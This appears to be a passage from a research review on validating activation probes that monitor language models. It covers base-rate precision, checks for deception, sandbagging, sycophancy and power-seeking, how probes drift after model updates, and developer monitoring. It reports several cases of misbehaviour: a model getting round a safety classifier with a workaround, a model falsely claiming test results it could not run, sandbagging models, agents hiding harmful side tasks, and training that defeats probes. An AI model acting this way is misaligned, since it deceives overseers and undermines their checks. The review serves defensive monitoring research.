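Even a probe that passes these controls can produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive, and catches 95% of the deceptive ones at a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones, so only 95 of its 1,094 flags, or about 9%, are correct. In general,

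precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where precision is the share of flags that are correct, π is the share of responses that are deceptive, r is the share of those that the probe catches and f is the false positive rate. On a test set that is half deceptive, the same probe would have a precision of 99%.

AUROC can't replace this calculation, because a probe with these two rates could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.94 to above 0.999, depending on its performance at other thresholds.

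In the example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, with no loss of detection, for half of the flags to be correct. Even with no false alarms, a researcher would need to test about 3,150 honest responses to be 95% confident that the true rate was that low. Those responses also need to resemble the ones the monitor will check, including fiction and honest answers given under pressure.

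A second monitor can remove many false alarms. If it confirms 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, about 86 correct and 50 false flags remain, which raises precision to 63%. The second monitor has to check only the 1,094 flagged responses. The improvement will be smaller if both monitors make the same mistakes, for example by treating a villain's dialogue as deception.

### Matching the checks to the behaviour

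The table lists suggested checks for each behaviour. An asterisk marks a recommendation inferred from related experiments. For recommendations without an asterisk, researchers have tried the check or the source of labels on that behaviour.

| Behaviour | Main confound | Hardest useful negatives | Source of labels | Held-out shift | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Following or breaking an instruction | Honest replies with the same prompt or the same wording | Answers with and without pressure; tool records for agents | Instructed to spontaneous deception | Remove the direction and count the model's own lies* |
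| Sandbagging | Wrong answers and odd answer formats | Genuine mistakes on equally hard questions* | Performance with and without a password | A new task and a new sandbagging model | Remove the direction and see whether performance rises* |
| Sycophancy | Agreement, falsehood | Agreement with users who are right | Answers with and without the user's claim | Factual claims to opinions | Reduce deference without reducing correct agreement |
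| Power-seeking | Instructions, task difficulty, tempting situations | The same request when the task needs it* | What the task required and how the agent used its access* | Instructed to unprompted behaviour; new kinds of resource* | Remove the direction and count unneeded acquisitions* |
| Properties of the situation | Vocabulary and format | Harmless text that looks alarming | Ratings or the known origin of the text | Longer texts, other languages and formats | Only for claims about how the model responds* |

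The deception row lists instructions first because they have misled so many probes, including some that von Klinski and colleagues tested with square brackets. Negative examples with the same prompt or wording as the lies revealed flaws in several probes that had good overall scores. Belief elicitation can supply labels for plain lies but not for omissions.

The test on spontaneous deception is essential because a good overall score can hide a failure on spontaneous lies. *Telling FIBS* adds two harder tests. One uses long transcripts from SHADE-Arena, where an agent has a harmful side task and must avoid raising suspicion. The other uses models that lie about a hidden goal. Earlier probes had failed on hidden goals, but Hollinsworth and colleagues report that theirs were highly effective there. They trained on much more varied falsehoods and used more flexible probes, so a failed test can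 be a reason to improve the probe. For a monitor with a narrower purpose, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* recommends matching the probe to the kind of deception the operator expects.

The causal test for deception is only partly established. Bajwa and Poesio tried steering and saw little change in how deceptively the model behaved. A stronger test would be to ablate the probe's direction in a model that lies spontaneously and measure whether it lies less.

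A sandbagging probe could score well by detecting any wrong answer, so it needs genuine mistakes as negative examples. A password-locked model helps with the labels because its performance with the password shows what it can do. One such model isn't enough, though, because Taylor and colleagues' probes worked on Cedar but failed on Oak. Ablation also looks promising. Crude changes to a model usually make its answers worse, so if removing a direction makes them better, general damage can't be the explanation. A null result wouldn't rule out sandbagging.

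Sycophancy has the best-tested set of checks, although different researchers ran them on different probes. The genuine-agreement control separates deference from agreement. Wrong answers the user didn't suggest are also useful negatives, because they separate deference from falsehood. Baez and colleagues showed that transfer from facts to opinions can be good in one model and poor in another, so each model needs its own test. The causal test is justified because Buchan found that steering against sycophancy also made the model reject true statements.

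Every entry for power-seeking is an inference, because nobody has published a probe to apply these checks to. The negatives follow from the definition: an agent that asks for administrator rights it needs should get a low score. A minimal-pair test could use two tasks that lead to the same request, with earlier text showing that only one of them needs the extra access.

Examples of power-seeking will probably be scarce, and work on other behaviours suggests how to use the few that exist. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes for spam and dishonesty with between 1 and 10 positive examples. Using all the available negatives, instead of only as many negatives as positives, raised the AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. For spam, they also had a language model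 write extra positives. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned the language model's style. These methods only help with training, so showing that a power-seeking probe works would still require enough real cases to test it.

Properties of the situation are easier to label because the evidence is in the text. The negative examples should include harmless uses of alarming words, such as "emergency exit doors". Choosing negatives is harder for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, because legitimate security work involves very similar requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) therefore included these legitimate requests in both the training and test sets.

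Kramár and colleagues also tested on much longer texts than those used for training, which caused serious problems for earlier probe designs. For example, suppose a probe averages its scores over all tokens. If 20 harmful tokens score 5 each and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5 in a text of 200 tokens but only 0.005 in a text of 20,000. They developed a probe that takes the highest token score for each of several learned directions and adds these up, so harmless text around an attack doesn't lower the total. Tillman and Mossing tested two other shifts, between English and other languages and between chats and single passages.

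A causal test matters less for these properties. A probe can correctly detect that a user is asking about a medical emergency even if the model ignores the emergency. But anyone who claims that the model behaves better *because* it recognises that it is being tested needs to show that changing this recognition changes the behaviour.

### Checking again after the model changes

Developers often update a model after building a probe for it, and the old test scores may no longer apply. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and tested the same probes after 12 kinds of update. Storing the models' numbers at lower precision reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method.

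The damage also varied by target:

| What the probe detects | Updates that cut AUROC by at least 0.05 | Median change in detection at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High stakes | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Refusal or compliance | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

AUROC isn't enough for this check either. The high-stakes probes' median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of cases they detected at a 1% false positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. Duan didn't test probes for deception, sycophancy or power-seeking.

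Newly trained probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the models usually still carried the information but in a different direction. Duan could often repair the old probe without new labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, learning how to convert the new activations into the old ones, and applying the probe to the result. Judged by AUROC, this worked in all 111 cases that needed it.

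A repaired probe can still have the wrong threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the models with updated versions. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, but in the worst one the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the earlier example with 99,900 honest responses, that rise would increase false alarms from about 1,000 to about 15,000.

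A uniform shift in a probe's scores can raise its false positive rate without changing its AUROC. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, raising them all by 1.3 standard deviations takes the false positive rate at a fixed threshold from 1% to about 15%. If the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, the order of the scores stays the same, so the AUROC does too. In Shire and Kim's data, however, the spread of the scores changed as well as the average.

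They also tested repairs like Duan's. One version left the false positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and another did so in 13. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts worked better. In all nine cases from the first part of the study, it returned the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. This requires no new labels, but it doesn't show how many harmful prompts the probe still catches. Measuring that requires labelled examples of the behaviour, so the check is easy for harmful requests and hard for power-seeking.

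Probes need more frequent checks while a model is still training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all six pairs of models and probes. The paper concludes that monitoring a model during training has to include recalibrating the probe.

In their study of preference training, Hollinsworth and colleagues scored the trained model's replies by running them through the original model, whose activations hadn't changed. Training a new probe on the trained model gave about the same rates of undetected deception. But the original model's activations can only respond to what is in the transcript, so this method could miss a lie that depends on something the trained model learned during preference training.

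Training a model against a probe can change the model's activations so that the probe no longer detects the behaviour. This happened with fixed probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026).

### What AI developers monitor

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most detailed account of validating probes for a deployed product. Their results informed the probes that now monitor Gemini for cyber misuse, which is a property of the user's request. They used separate prompts for training, choosing thresholds and final testing, and the final tests included long attacks and jailbreaks of kinds absent from the training prompts. They chose thresholds to minimise a weighted combination of missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms for ordinary requests.

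The study's best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system used the probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of requests, to Flash. It had a lower weighted error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. Attackers who adapted to the monitor could still get past it, and the study covers only what users ask, not what the model does.

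Anthropic reports monitoring for a wider range of behaviours, but with less measurement of accuracy. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which documents the model's testing, describes a search of training transcripts for signs of deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The search used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of possible components. Unlike an ordinary probe's direction, these features are learned without labels. Anthropic then used contrasting pairs of examples to find the features that matched each concept.

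The system flagged a transcript if a feature's highest value was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. Staff then reviewed the most concerning groups. Anthropic used some of the findings to correct problems in training, but never used the features' values directly as a training signal. It presents the findings as case studies without detection rates, so they show that the method can find real problems but not how many it misses.

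In one case relevant to power-seeking, a safety classifier stopped Claude from adding a dangerous permission to a script, and Claude then wrote a workaround that would let the user add it later. Features for secrecy and policy violations became active, although the text mentioned neither. But a separate tool that describes activations in words suggested that Claude regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. A power-seeking probe built from such features would also fail to show whether the model believed it was doing something wrong.

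By September 2026, Anthropic was relying more on written descriptions of activations. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an automated investigator that compares these descriptions with what the model wrote. In one transcript, an early version of the model reported that its new game strategy "wins decisively" in test runs, although it couldn't run code. The descriptions suggested that it knew the test runs were invented. People reviewed the findings, but other monitoring had already flagged most of the cases, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. To check for sandbagging, Anthropic examined only the text of 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities and found no clear signs of deliberate underperformance.

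Anthropic has since had a language model judge from some of these readings how often awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice. It judged that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. To help measure this effect, researchers could use steering to reduce the model's awareness of a test and check whether it behaves worse.
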